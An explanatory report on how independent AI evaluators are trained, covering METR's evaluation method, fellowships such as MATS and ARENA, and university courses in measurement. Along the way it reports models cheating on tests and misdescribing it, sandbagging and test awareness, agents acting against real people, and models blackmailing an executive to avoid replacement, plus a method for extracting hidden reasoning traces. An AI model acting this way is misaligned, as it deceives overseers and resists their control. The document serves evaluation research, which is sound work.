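# How independent AI evaluators are trained outside frontier developers

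## What does an independent AI evaluator do, and what counts as training outside a developer?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Some evaluations measure capability, which is what the model can do, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. Others measure propensity, which is what the model tends to do, such as reporting a failed job as a success. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, run both kinds of test on their own products. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An independent evaluator also tests frontier models but does not work for the model's developer or a rival developer.

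The case for independent evaluators is much like the case for outside financial auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many facts about safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so more openness alone will not settle whether a developer's claims are true. Someone from outside has to check them. In US bills and policy debate, a body that would do this under law is called an independent verification organisation (IVO). For now, outsiders can mostly check only when a developer lets them.

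### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2025 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Later models have long surpassed it, but METR published an unusually detailed account of how it did the evaluation.

METR began by choosing two threats: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire money and computers and keep them while evading shutdown. It left out biological weapons, persuasion and several other dangers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, calls this stage risk modelling. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the evaluator traces a path from a capability to a real harm, then designs tests for steps along that path. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as if an inexperienced person wrote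 them.

METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A raw score would mean little without a human comparison, so METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks under the same instructions and averages the times of those who succeed. Tasks also need replacing over time. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that the current set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours of human work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

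To run the tasks, the evaluator puts the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and feeds the result of each action back to it. The evaluator then tries to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. AISI's methods include better prompts, extra training, extra tools and getting round the model's safeguards. The evaluator tunes this setup on a small development set of tasks and measures performance on a separate test set, because tuning on the test tasks would inflate the score. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's own scaffold, which seemed to do worse than METR's. Evaluators need such checks because a low score can result from poor elicitation as well as from a weak model.

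METR normally runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. These could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair. Runs can also do damage, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them took sustained action against real people. AISI restarted most of its testing only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

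After the runs, METR looked for cheating, meaning success through a bug or a forbidden shortcut. An automated monitor read 385 runs and flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Scoring those 14 as failures lowered the central estimate of the model's ability by about an hour. Seven months later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got an estimate of 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. It declined to treat either number as a robust measurement. People still read transcripts because asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat on some cyber tasks, and when questioned, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

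It is harder to check for evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research (2026), another testing organisation, defines as a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. In a capability test, the concern is that the model will sandbag, or deliberately underperform. METR and its monitor reviewed 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging, though METR conceded that it might not have found direct evidence even if sandbagging had occurred. This method may also stop working eventually. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers follow a model's conduct are weakening.

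If a model behaves well in a propensity test because it has spotted the test, the result reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may just say so less often, so the lower rate is not necessarily an improvement. One remedy is to make the test more convincing. AISI built a setting that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models in it raised the possibility of a test much less often.

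METR then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, measured in human working time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that spread reflects which tasks happened to be in the set. For instance, removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

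METR also assessed models that OpenAI had not built yet. It resampled its data many times, extended the past growth rate from each resample, and took a value near the top of the range, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even 20 hours would fall short of what either threat required, and concluded that the risk was low unless the trend broke.

The last step is the report. METR sent OpenAI a draft ten days after first getting access, and two days after learning that a bug might have affected the copy of the model it was testing. In the published version, METR lists the claims it accepted from OpenAI without verifying them, including that OpenAI had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Without these disclosures, readers would put too much weight on the conclusion.

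### The skills behind the steps

Research engineering takes up most of an evaluator's time. This includes building tasks, scaffolds and sealed test environments, and keeping a thousand runs going. The runs are only meaningful if the experiment is well designed. AISI decides on its method and the format of its results before it gets the model, so it has less to improvise under deadline. Evaluators also need enough statistics to know how much a result would change if a few tasks or scoring decisions were different.

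Evaluators also need to understand the threat they are testing for, and a good programmer may know nothing about it. At AISI, specialists write the marking schemes for automated tests and probe models by hand in their own fields. Finally, evaluators need to report clearly, a skill that is easy to underrate. They have to tell a minister or a journalist what the test found, what it could not have found, and who had a say over the wording.

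Nobody needs to be excellent at all five, because evaluators can work in teams. Eleven people contributed to METR's capability study of November 2026, for example. An employer can look for the mix of skills it wants with a work test, a hiring exercise that imitates the job and is scored on the result.

### What public models can teach

A newcomer can practise most of this without anyone's permission. The November study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used only models available to the public. The tools are also free. AISI has released Inspect, the framework it uses to write its own tests, and METR has released Hawk, its system for running evaluations at very large scale. At least one government unit uses Hawk, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

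Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are better still for learning, because students can retrain them and remove their safeguards. Some are also fairly capable. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Only a developer can supply certain material, such as a "helpful-only" version of a model or the model's raw chain of thought. A helpful-only version lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the ordinary GPT-5 took covert, deceptive actions in 2.46% of cases across 24 test settings, compared with 28.36% for the helpful-only version. The raw chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic,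 Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR this reasoning from their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI in-house.

It is hard to see how anyone could learn to weigh that second sort of evidence from published work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a student who reads it may still have little idea how to reach such conclusions.

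Working quickly on a borrowed model is also hard to practise. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that testers often share a single connection with a cap on its use. And a developer can decline to lend the model at all. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that even AISI has no legal power to demand one. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that two of the largest developers would not give AISI their new models.

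Evaluators can learn the craft in public, but mostly not how to judge what goes on inside a company. That judgement may be becoming more important. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests, before any public release. If he is right, evaluators who have worked only on public models have practised on the less important part of the problem.

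### Who employs evaluators

Government institutes, such as AISI, a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, test frontier models. Third-party testers, such as METR, do similar work outside government. METR relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. Academic groups contribute methods and some testing. MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is among the university groups with an author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Contractors build tests to order. EquiStamp, for example, received a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on unpublished software flaws, and its chief executive told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

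An embedded assessor can come from any of these. The term refers to an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access close to an employee's, but is paid by someone else.

### Three questions about "outside"

People who discuss training "outside the developers" often treat three questions as one: where a person learned the work, who paid for the training and mentored it, and where the person works now.

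An evaluator may train in one place and work in another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents an open tool for measuring evaluation awareness. The lead authors did the work at LASR Labs, which runs a research fellowship, a fixed-term and usually paid programme in which newcomers do research under a mentor. Two of their co-authors are at AISI. We can't tell from this where the lead authors will take their first job afterwards (their placement), or whether they will still be doing independent evaluation some years later. A programme's retention is the share of its graduates who are still doing that work.

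Three invented careers make the differences plainer.

| | Learned the work at | Money and mentor | Works now at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | a university, on open-weight models | public grant; a professor | a government institute |
| Tomasz | a nonprofit's fellowship | a developer's donation; a mentor on that developer's staff | a third-party tester |
| Dele | a third-party tester, on the job | private donors; the tester's senior staff | a frontier developer |

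Ruth is about as far outside a developer as anyone gets, but she will sometimes test models that a developer has chosen to lend her, perhaps with software that a developer wrote. For example, AISI built its more realistic test setting on Petri, a free tool from Anthropic.

Tomasz is an independent evaluator by any ordinary definition, and he has never worked for a developer. But he learned what a good test looks like from an employee of a company he may now have to judge. His mentor knows where such models fail, which could help him, but he could also have picked up the company's blind spots. His employment record wouldn't show either effect.

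Dele trained entirely outside developers but is not an independent evaluator. Dele would therefore count as someone trained outside developers, but not as someone available to check them. If Dele later returned to the tester, Brundage and colleagues would want a cooling-off period first, as they would for a move in the other direction.

Training counts as outside a developer only if the learner was not on a developer's staff at the time. All three meet that minimum. How far outside each of them was depends on who funded and mentored them, and on how much their employer needs the developers' goodwill. METR, for example, wrote in its Frontier Risk Report that it had sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected such decisions.

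## How do research fellowships and mentorship programmes teach evaluation?

Research fellowships teach evaluation mostly by apprenticeship, and fellows usually publish the resulting work. The largest such fellowship in AI safety is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. MATS counted 631 alumni in late summer 2026. Many of them never built an evaluation, since the programme also covers policy, mathematics, biosecurity and the inner workings of neural networks. But several of its mentors work as evaluators at METR, Apollo Research and AISI, and it has left an unusually full record of how it picks and trains people.

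### Getting into MATS

The first stage of applying for the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 was a general application, which usually required two long written answers, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. Applicants also chose one or more tracks. Most evaluation work is in the Empirical track, where applicants who pass the first stage take one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill. The coding test lasts three to five hours.

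Those who do well then apply to "streams", each of which is a mentor or a group of mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors read the applications, often set their own interviews or work tests, and rank the people they want. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to match applicants with streams. MATS's *Summer 2026* forbids applicants to write any part of their application with a language model unless a particular test allows it. MATS itself used a language model that season to screen and score applicants.

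An unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives these numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an invitation to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
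| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

About one in seventeen applicants got an offer, including about one in six of those whose applications reached a mentor. Elsewhere, the same analysis gives a figure of roughly 600 people for the mentor stage, which probably refers to the Empirical track, where 638 reached that stage.

MATS's official pages support most of this. They list 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the summer cohort, and MATS states that it selects about 4–7% of applicants. For 120 places, that implies roughly 1,700 to 3,000 applications. The exact total of 2,203 comes only from the unsigned analysis.

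Evaluation is one of the bigger subjects on offer. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts 34 of the summer's empirical streams by topic and puts 11 under dangerous-capability evaluations. Of the 699 people who applied to at least one of those 11, 60 got onto a mentor's list.

It is hard to tell from an application who those 60 will be. The analysis tried to predict them from scores for research skill, machine-learning engineering, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills. Given one applicant whom an evaluation mentor ranked and one whom none did, the resulting formula would identify the ranked applicant about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, the figure was 84%. Oddly, the strongest predictor for the evaluation streams was soft skills, and applicants with higher scores were less likely to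 be ranked. A language model based those scores on written materials, so they may reflect polish more than the ability to explain a result to a minister.

Coding tests have a similar weakness. MATS (2026) compared three cohorts and found that scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. This weak relation is probably partly an artefact, because mentors only rate people who were good enough to be admitted. Even so, all the application data combined explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS (2026) recommends giving the coding test less weight.

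The alternative is to watch people do research, as Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, does in his MATS stream. His applicants start with about ten hours of independent research on a problem of their choice. For summer 2026, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), around 32 candidates then did a five-week online trial, and a subset continued to the full programme. This must give a much better idea of what a person can do, but few mentors could spare five weeks for people they may turn away.

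### Twelve weeks with a mentor

The main programme lasts ten to twelve weeks, full time. In the Anthropic stream, researchers first pitch projects to the fellows, who have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. From the second week, each project has a primary mentor, normally the person who pitched it. Other mentors assign a topic. In the autumn 2026 stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and left the tactics to the fellows (MATS, *Autumn 2026*).

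After that, the routine is much the same everywhere. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and send questions over Slack in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who keeps the project on track and helps with obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. MATS expects each empirical project to produce something concrete, such as a paper or a suite of evaluations.

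Several streams teach evaluation directly:

- Megan Kinniment, first author of METR's capability study of November 2026, has offered a stream on dangerous-capability evaluations. MATS's *Megan Kinniment* lists possible projects, including tests in which a model can choose to sabotage a product or evade monitoring. She also thinks it is "healthy to read transcripts", as METR's reviewers do when they check for cheating.
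- David Peinador Veiga, of the company Lila Sciences, leads one on dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and materials science. According to MATS, developers have used his earlier biosafety tests in the safety reports for Meta's Muse Spark and several Claude models.
- Apollo Research runs one on monitors that catch a model scheming, meaning pursuing hidden aims. Everyone in it works on a single project, with two hour-long calls a week, and the mentor hopes that within a few weeks the fellows will understand it better than he does.

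Money is not much of an obstacle for those who get in. MATS's Winter 2027 fellows receive $6,400 a month plus housing and meals, and those on technical projects can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. Co-executive director Ryan Kidd said in January 2026 that hardly anyone used up the $12,000 then available for computing over the whole programme (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast).

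A fellowship like this is good practice in building tests and designing experiments, but it is less like a real pre-release evaluation. A fellow can spend three months on one question and publish when the answer is ready. Fellows seldom have to rush tests on a model they can access only temporarily, or agree wording with a developer's lawyers, so they would have to learn these parts of the job from an employer.

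About three quarters of MATS fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which MATS advertises as a normal part of the path. More than 80% of applicants for the extension get it. Kidd thinks a lot of the best follow-up research happens during the extension, which makes sense because twelve weeks is barely enough time to build a new benchmark and find its flaws. In August 2026, MATS also opened applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months, and evaluations are among the subjects it wants residents to work on.

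How much of the benefit comes from teaching is less clear. In a voluntary 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni what the programme had done for them. Better research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions; a stronger CV had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Happy alumni are more likely to answer such a survey, but even these respondents mentioned career benefits about as often as better skills.

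### What fellows' evaluations look like

One early example is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an October 2023 paper that MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* still features. Meg Tong worked on it as a fellow, and her co-authors included Ethan Perez of Anthropic. The team gave five AI assistants four kinds of free-form writing task and found that all five consistently showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

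They then looked for a cause in the data that developers use to train assistants, in which people choose the better of two responses. People were more likely to choose responses that matched a user's views. Both people and the models trained to imitate their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The project therefore measured a propensity and partly explained it. The models are now obsolete, but the design is still good for a beginner to study because it needed no privileged access to the assistants.

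In a more adversarial project from August 2026, Alexander Panfilov, Joachim Schaeffer and colleagues recovered the raw reasoning that developers now hide. Several developers send this reasoning to the customer only as encrypted text, which the customer's software returns with the next request. The team noticed that these encrypted blocks also worked in other conversations, for other users and with other models from the same developer. They passed a block from a strong model to a weaker, less guarded one and got the weaker model to write out the contents in plain text. This worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

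Many programmers had posted session logs online without knowing what the encrypted parts contained. The team decoded 315,320 blocks from these logs and recovered 182 credentials, such as passwords or access keys, and 367 pieces of personal information. They told the companies before publishing and proposed fixes. Their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, describes a security test more than a standard capability evaluation. But the fellows found a serious fault in three developers' products from outside those companies, in material that evaluators normally have to ask developers for.

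Other fellowships produce evaluations too, as LASR Labs did with EvalDetectBench.

### Why retrained people still miss the bar

Many people retrain and then can't find a job in AI safety, even though employers complain that they can't fill their posts. Kidd attributes this to a shortage of management capacity. Safety teams have been growing very fast, and he had heard of managers with 10 to 20 people reporting to them. A new hire who needs close supervision can slow such a team down more than they help it. Employers therefore wait for people who will soon be able to lead a project, and someone who has finished a course or two generally can't.

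Kidd says that to get past this, a candidate needs a finished piece of research with their name on it, enough technical skill (which now includes using AI tools), and a reference from someone the employer trusts. People who arrive at MATS with research experience do much better on average, and he recommends that many people stay at university for a PhD. But MATS is open to beginners. The median fellow was 27, and about a fifth did not yet have a bachelor's degree.

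Employers want different kinds of researchers depending on their size. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 MATS report based on interviews with 31 senior people in the field, divides researchers into three types. Connectors turn a theoretical worry into a new line of research. Iterators run the experiments that develop it. Amplifiers manage people and projects. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff mostly wanted iterators with some experience, while those with 10 to 30 also particularly wanted amplifiers. Most of the evaluation work described so far, such as building tasks and running models, is the kind iterators do.

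Kidd expected amplifiers to become the most sought-after type within a year or two, as coding agents take over routine engineering. MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and concluded that automation was raising the standard expected of newcomers. These views are consistent: if an agent can write the test harness, a junior person who can only write test harnesses is not much use, but someone still has to judge whether the harness measures anything. Among other remedies, MATS proposed letting trainees work on production codebases, the software that an organisation relies on.

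Kidd runs a training programme, so he benefits if the problem is a shortage of well-trained people. He also relies on what employers say they want, and employers are not always good judges of that. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the published evidence, warns that the only available sources are often outdated or unreliable. But MATS's own data support him on references, since a referee from an AI safety organisation improved an applicant's chances more than any other type of referee. This is a problem for outsiders, who need to know someone in the field to get the training that would introduce them to it.

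### Programmes before and alongside MATS

MATS tells applicants to build technical skills at bootcamps such as ARENA and research experience through programmes such as SPAR. The programmes differ widely in what they expect of a beginner. The programme lengths below are typical of recent rounds and change from year to year.

| Programme | Who it suits | Format | What participants do |
|---|---|---|---|
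| ARENA | good programmers new to AI safety | four to five weeks, full time, London | set exercises, then a short project |
| Apart Research | almost anyone | a weekend, online or at local sites | a small team project; promising teams get months of further support |
| SPAR | students and people with jobs | about three months, part time, remote | a mentor's research project |
| ERA | early-career researchers | eight to ten weeks, Cambridge | an individual project, technical or in policy |
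| Pivotal | early-career researchers | about nine weeks, London | an individual project, technical or in policy |
| LASR Labs | people ready for technical research | about three months, London | a paper, written in a small team |
| Astra | people close to a full-time research job | three to six months, Berkeley | research with a senior mentor |

Unlike the other programmes, ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) has a fixed syllabus with a unit on evaluations. The 2025 version had four sets of exercises that followed the steps of a real evaluation fairly closely.

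The first covers design. Learners pick a property that might make a model dangerous, such as a tendency to seek power, and write down how it could lead to harm. They then define the property precisely enough to test and write a few multiple-choice questions to reveal it. Beginners tend to find this harder than they expect, because a question meant to detect power-seeking may only test whether the model can identify which answer sounds bad.

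In the second set, learners give a language model their best questions as examples and have it write hundreds more. They vary the prompts because the model otherwise produces near-copies. They then write a marking scheme, have a model grade every question against it, and throw out the weak ones. They also read samples of the questions themselves, because the grader makes mistakes.

The third introduces Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. A test in Inspect has a dataset, a "solver" that controls how the model answers, and a "scorer" that marks the answer. Learners write their own solvers, such as one that asks the model to reason first or one that has it criticise its answer and try again. Running the same questions through different solvers shows how much a result depends on the setup as well as the model.

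In the last set, learners build agents. They start with one that does arithmetic by calling a calculator, which is enough to teach how a scaffold works. Next they build one that plays the Wikipedia game, in which the player must get from one article to another using only the links on each page. The first version usually plays badly, so learners practise elicitation on a small scale by improving it with better prompts, a requirement to plan before acting, and extra tools.

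Someone who finishes these exercises can build and run a simple evaluation. The exercises don't involve paying professionals for a human baseline, keeping a thousand long runs going, or checking whether a model has cheated, because a bootcamp of a few weeks doesn't have the money or time.

Like MATS, the remaining programmes teach through projects, so what a person learns about evaluation depends on the mentor. An Apart weekend is long enough to try out an idea for a test and discover its main flaw. SPAR starts teaching before admission, by advising applicants to explain why a proposed solution works and to give the rationale and expected data for any experiment. LASR participants write papers in teams, which is closer to how evaluators work in practice.

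### Fellowships inside a developer's orbit

Developers also run fellowships. The best known is the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds and mentors engineers and researchers for several months of safety research. It is harder to get into than MATS; Kidd recalled an acceptance rate of about 2%.

Anthropic's fellowship teaches much the same skills that independent evaluators use. When the programme launched, Anthropic expected fellows to work mainly with open models and public interfaces, as outsiders do. Anthropic says over 80% of the first cohort produced papers. One topic was agentic misalignment, and METR or Apollo could have published that research as an evaluation. It tested models from several developers, including Anthropic, as agents in a simulated company. The models found information that they were about to be replaced, and some tried to blackmail an executive to prevent it.

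Anthropic's programme differs in who chooses the questions and what happens afterwards. Anthropic picks the research areas, and its staff supervise the work. More than 40% of the first cohort then joined Anthropic as full-time employees. For Anthropic, the programme is a long and thorough work test. A fellow who joins the company gets a good job but is no longer available as an independent evaluator. The training would still meet the minimum standard for being outside a developer, but in every other respect it is about as close to training inside one as it can be.

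### Who mentors the fellows, and who pays

Developers' employees also mentor in independent programmes, which makes the contrast less sharp. MATS advertises mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A fellow might spend three months on a project that an Anthropic researcher proposed, and report to that researcher. Tomasz, the invented fellow with a mentor on a developer's staff, was in this position. A critic could fairly ask whether such a fellow is training outside the developers at all.

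By a rough count, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 34 streams in the Empirical track for winter 2027, only 12 of which include an organisation's name.

| Name on the stream | Number of streams |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer (Anthropic) | 1 |
| Government institute (AISI) | 2 |
| Third-party tester (Apollo Research) | 2 |
| Other organisations, such as Redwood Research and SecureBio | 7 |
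| Individual people or teams, with no employer in the name | 22 |

The last row groups together people from different organisations, including Nanda and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Sydney Von Arx, who works on adversarial stress-testing at METR. Counting streams also understates Anthropic's presence, because its single stream pools many mentors. At the equivalent session in summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere pitched projects.

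But developers can supply many mentors without taking a large share of the fellows. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* records how many applicants each summer stream ranked. The joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream ranked 6, while AISI's red-team stream and the stream led by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn each ranked 10. These numbers don't suggest that developers were taking most of the cohort, but they are only a hint, because being ranked is not the same as getting a place.

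Mentors who work for AI developers may influence which questions fellows learn to ask. In the Anthropic stream, the person who pitched a project is also the main decision-maker at its key milestones. A fellow there may become very good at testing models but never think to test whether a company keeps its safety promises. Crude censorship is a less plausible worry, as there is little sign of it. The sycophancy paper criticised the assistants of the company where one of its senior authors worked, and the paper on stolen reasoning embarrassed three developers. Excluding developers' staff would also deprive a programme of their knowledge of frontier models.

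MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, about 96% of it from two philanthropic funders. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave some $15.5 million, and Good Ventures, the closely linked foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave another $4.6 million. Developers gave only free use of their products, which MATS could lose with little effect: roughly $35,000 worth from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026.

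MATS responds to doubts about its independence by saying it is a philanthropically funded nonprofit with "no financial stake in the AI industry". This seems true of MATS's own finances, but Moskovitz, one of its donors, was an early investor in Anthropic. Relying on one source of money is also a risk, and the funder, Coefficient Giving, employs at least three of MATS's biosecurity mentors.

Kidd's second defence is that MATS works like an index fund. It backs many research agendas at once and tries not to favour any, so no single employer's view should dominate. This answers the worry about mentors better than the worry about money, but it protects the programme as a whole more than it protects any one fellow, who usually has one main mentor and one project. Applicants can reduce this risk through their choice of streams. They may apply to any number within a track, and someone who wants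 to learn evaluation from independent evaluators can apply only to those run by METR, Apollo and AISI staff.

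## What do university courses on AI evaluation teach?

University courses spend more time than most fellowships on the theory of measurement, especially on whether a test score means what people take it to mean. The fullest example so far is the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which ran from February to May 2026. Its home page, *The world’s first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation*, lists 40 funded places, with most of the teaching online and a final week in Valencia, Spain.

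Coefficient Giving, also the largest donor to MATS, paid for the programme. ValgrAI, which awards the diploma, is a nonprofit foundation of the regional government, companies and five public universities, according to Generalitat Valenciana's *Valgrai*. *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, by participant Israel Mason-Williams (2026), puts the number of applicants at more than 600, so about one in fifteen got in, close to the acceptance rate at MATS.

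The organisers put the diploma's total workload at 150 hours, but this almost certainly covers only the scheduled part, with reading, assignments and project work on top. The home page divides the 150 hours into 90 hours online, 20 hours of hands-on classes and 40 hours in Valencia. The organisers also gave a figure of about 20 hours a week, which would use up 150 hours before the end of March. The diploma is worth 15 ECTS credits, the European unit of study. VUB's *Governance and organisational aspects of AI through the prism of law*, a course page from a Brussels university, equates one credit with roughly 25 to 30 hours, including private study, so 15 credits would be 375 to 450 hours.

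### The ten modules

The online part began with an introduction to evaluation and a module on how language models and other AI systems work. It then covered metrics, experimental method, and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for comparing models). Another module taught red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Others covered interpretability, tests of alignment and control, law and policy, and the effects of AI on society. Each module included a small project with common tools such as Inspect, the AISI software that ARENA also teaches.

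A self-taught evaluator is probably most likely to have missed the tenth subject, construct-based evaluation. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability or honesty. A typical benchmark is a set of hard questions, scored by the percentage a model gets right. Designers of construct-based tests instead start from the quality and work out how much of it each task demands.

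Researchers in Valencia helped develop a method of this kind, called ADeLe, which predicts whether a model will succeed at a task it has not been tested on. *Newsletter may 2026* (2026), from VRAIN, an AI institute at the city's polytechnic university, reports that the predictions are correct about 90% of the time. Such a prediction is more useful to a regulator than a percentage score on a benchmark, because benchmarks rarely include the tasks that matter in real use.

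### What psychometrics adds to a benchmark score

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits with tests, is central to Stanford University's *CS 321M* (2026), a graduate course on AI measurement. The Valencia programme also drew on it.

One of its main tools is item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

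P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 2. A stronger model, with ability 2, has a 50% chance on the harder question. If testers give the weaker model only the easy questions and the stronger model only the hard ones, the weaker model will get the higher raw score, 73% to 50%. Item response theory can correct this only if the two tests share some questions or other models have taken both, because otherwise a high score could mean either an easy test or a strong model.

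METR's time-horizon curve has nearly the same form as the Rasch model's, but it uses the time a task takes a skilled person instead of an estimated difficulty.

If every AI model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as their raw scores do. More elaborate versions are still useful because they also estimate how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. Dinesh Katupputhur Ramprasath, a student on the Stanford course, used such estimates to shorten existing benchmarks. On two well-designed benchmarks, as few as 5% of the questions almost reproduced the full ranking, but on a third, poorly structured one, no subset was adequate. Shortening a benchmark that much would help a tester who has only brief access to a model.

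In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's evaluation body, also used item response theory to combine its benchmarks and judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report but did worse on tests CAISI had kept back.

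Another technique, generalizability theory, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from sources such as the model, the task and the judge that marks the answers, often another language model. Gilbert Gao, also at Stanford, applied it to six models that use software tools. With three judges, 38.7% of the variation involved the choice of judge. He also found that reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, would level off at about 0.55 however many tasks he added. An evaluator who knew this would add judges and test a wider range of skills before writing another 200 tasks.

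A reliable test gives steady results but can still measure the wrong thing. Psychometricians use the term validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to, and validity has several parts. Criterion validity, for example, is whether a score predicts performance elsewhere. Garrett Alarcon wrote 3,827 questions from public US military manuals and gave them to eleven models. The two models with the best scores on general benchmarks came seventh and tenth on these questions.

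For her project, Emma Beharry examined a new benchmark meant to detect four kinds of deception, including outright falsehood and concealment. The scores grouped mainly by which model did the judging, and hardly by the kind of deception. This is a warning for anyone who tests propensities, because an evaluator who published four separate deception scores from this benchmark would mostly be describing the judges.

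Methods from psychology do not always work on AI models. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) describes a paper on personality questionnaires given to language models. In that paper, a tendency to answer in one direction regardless of the question accounted for 81–90% of the models' apparent personality, compared with 9–16% in people. A course that taught only the formulas behind such methods would therefore give students a false sense of precision.

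### The week in Valencia

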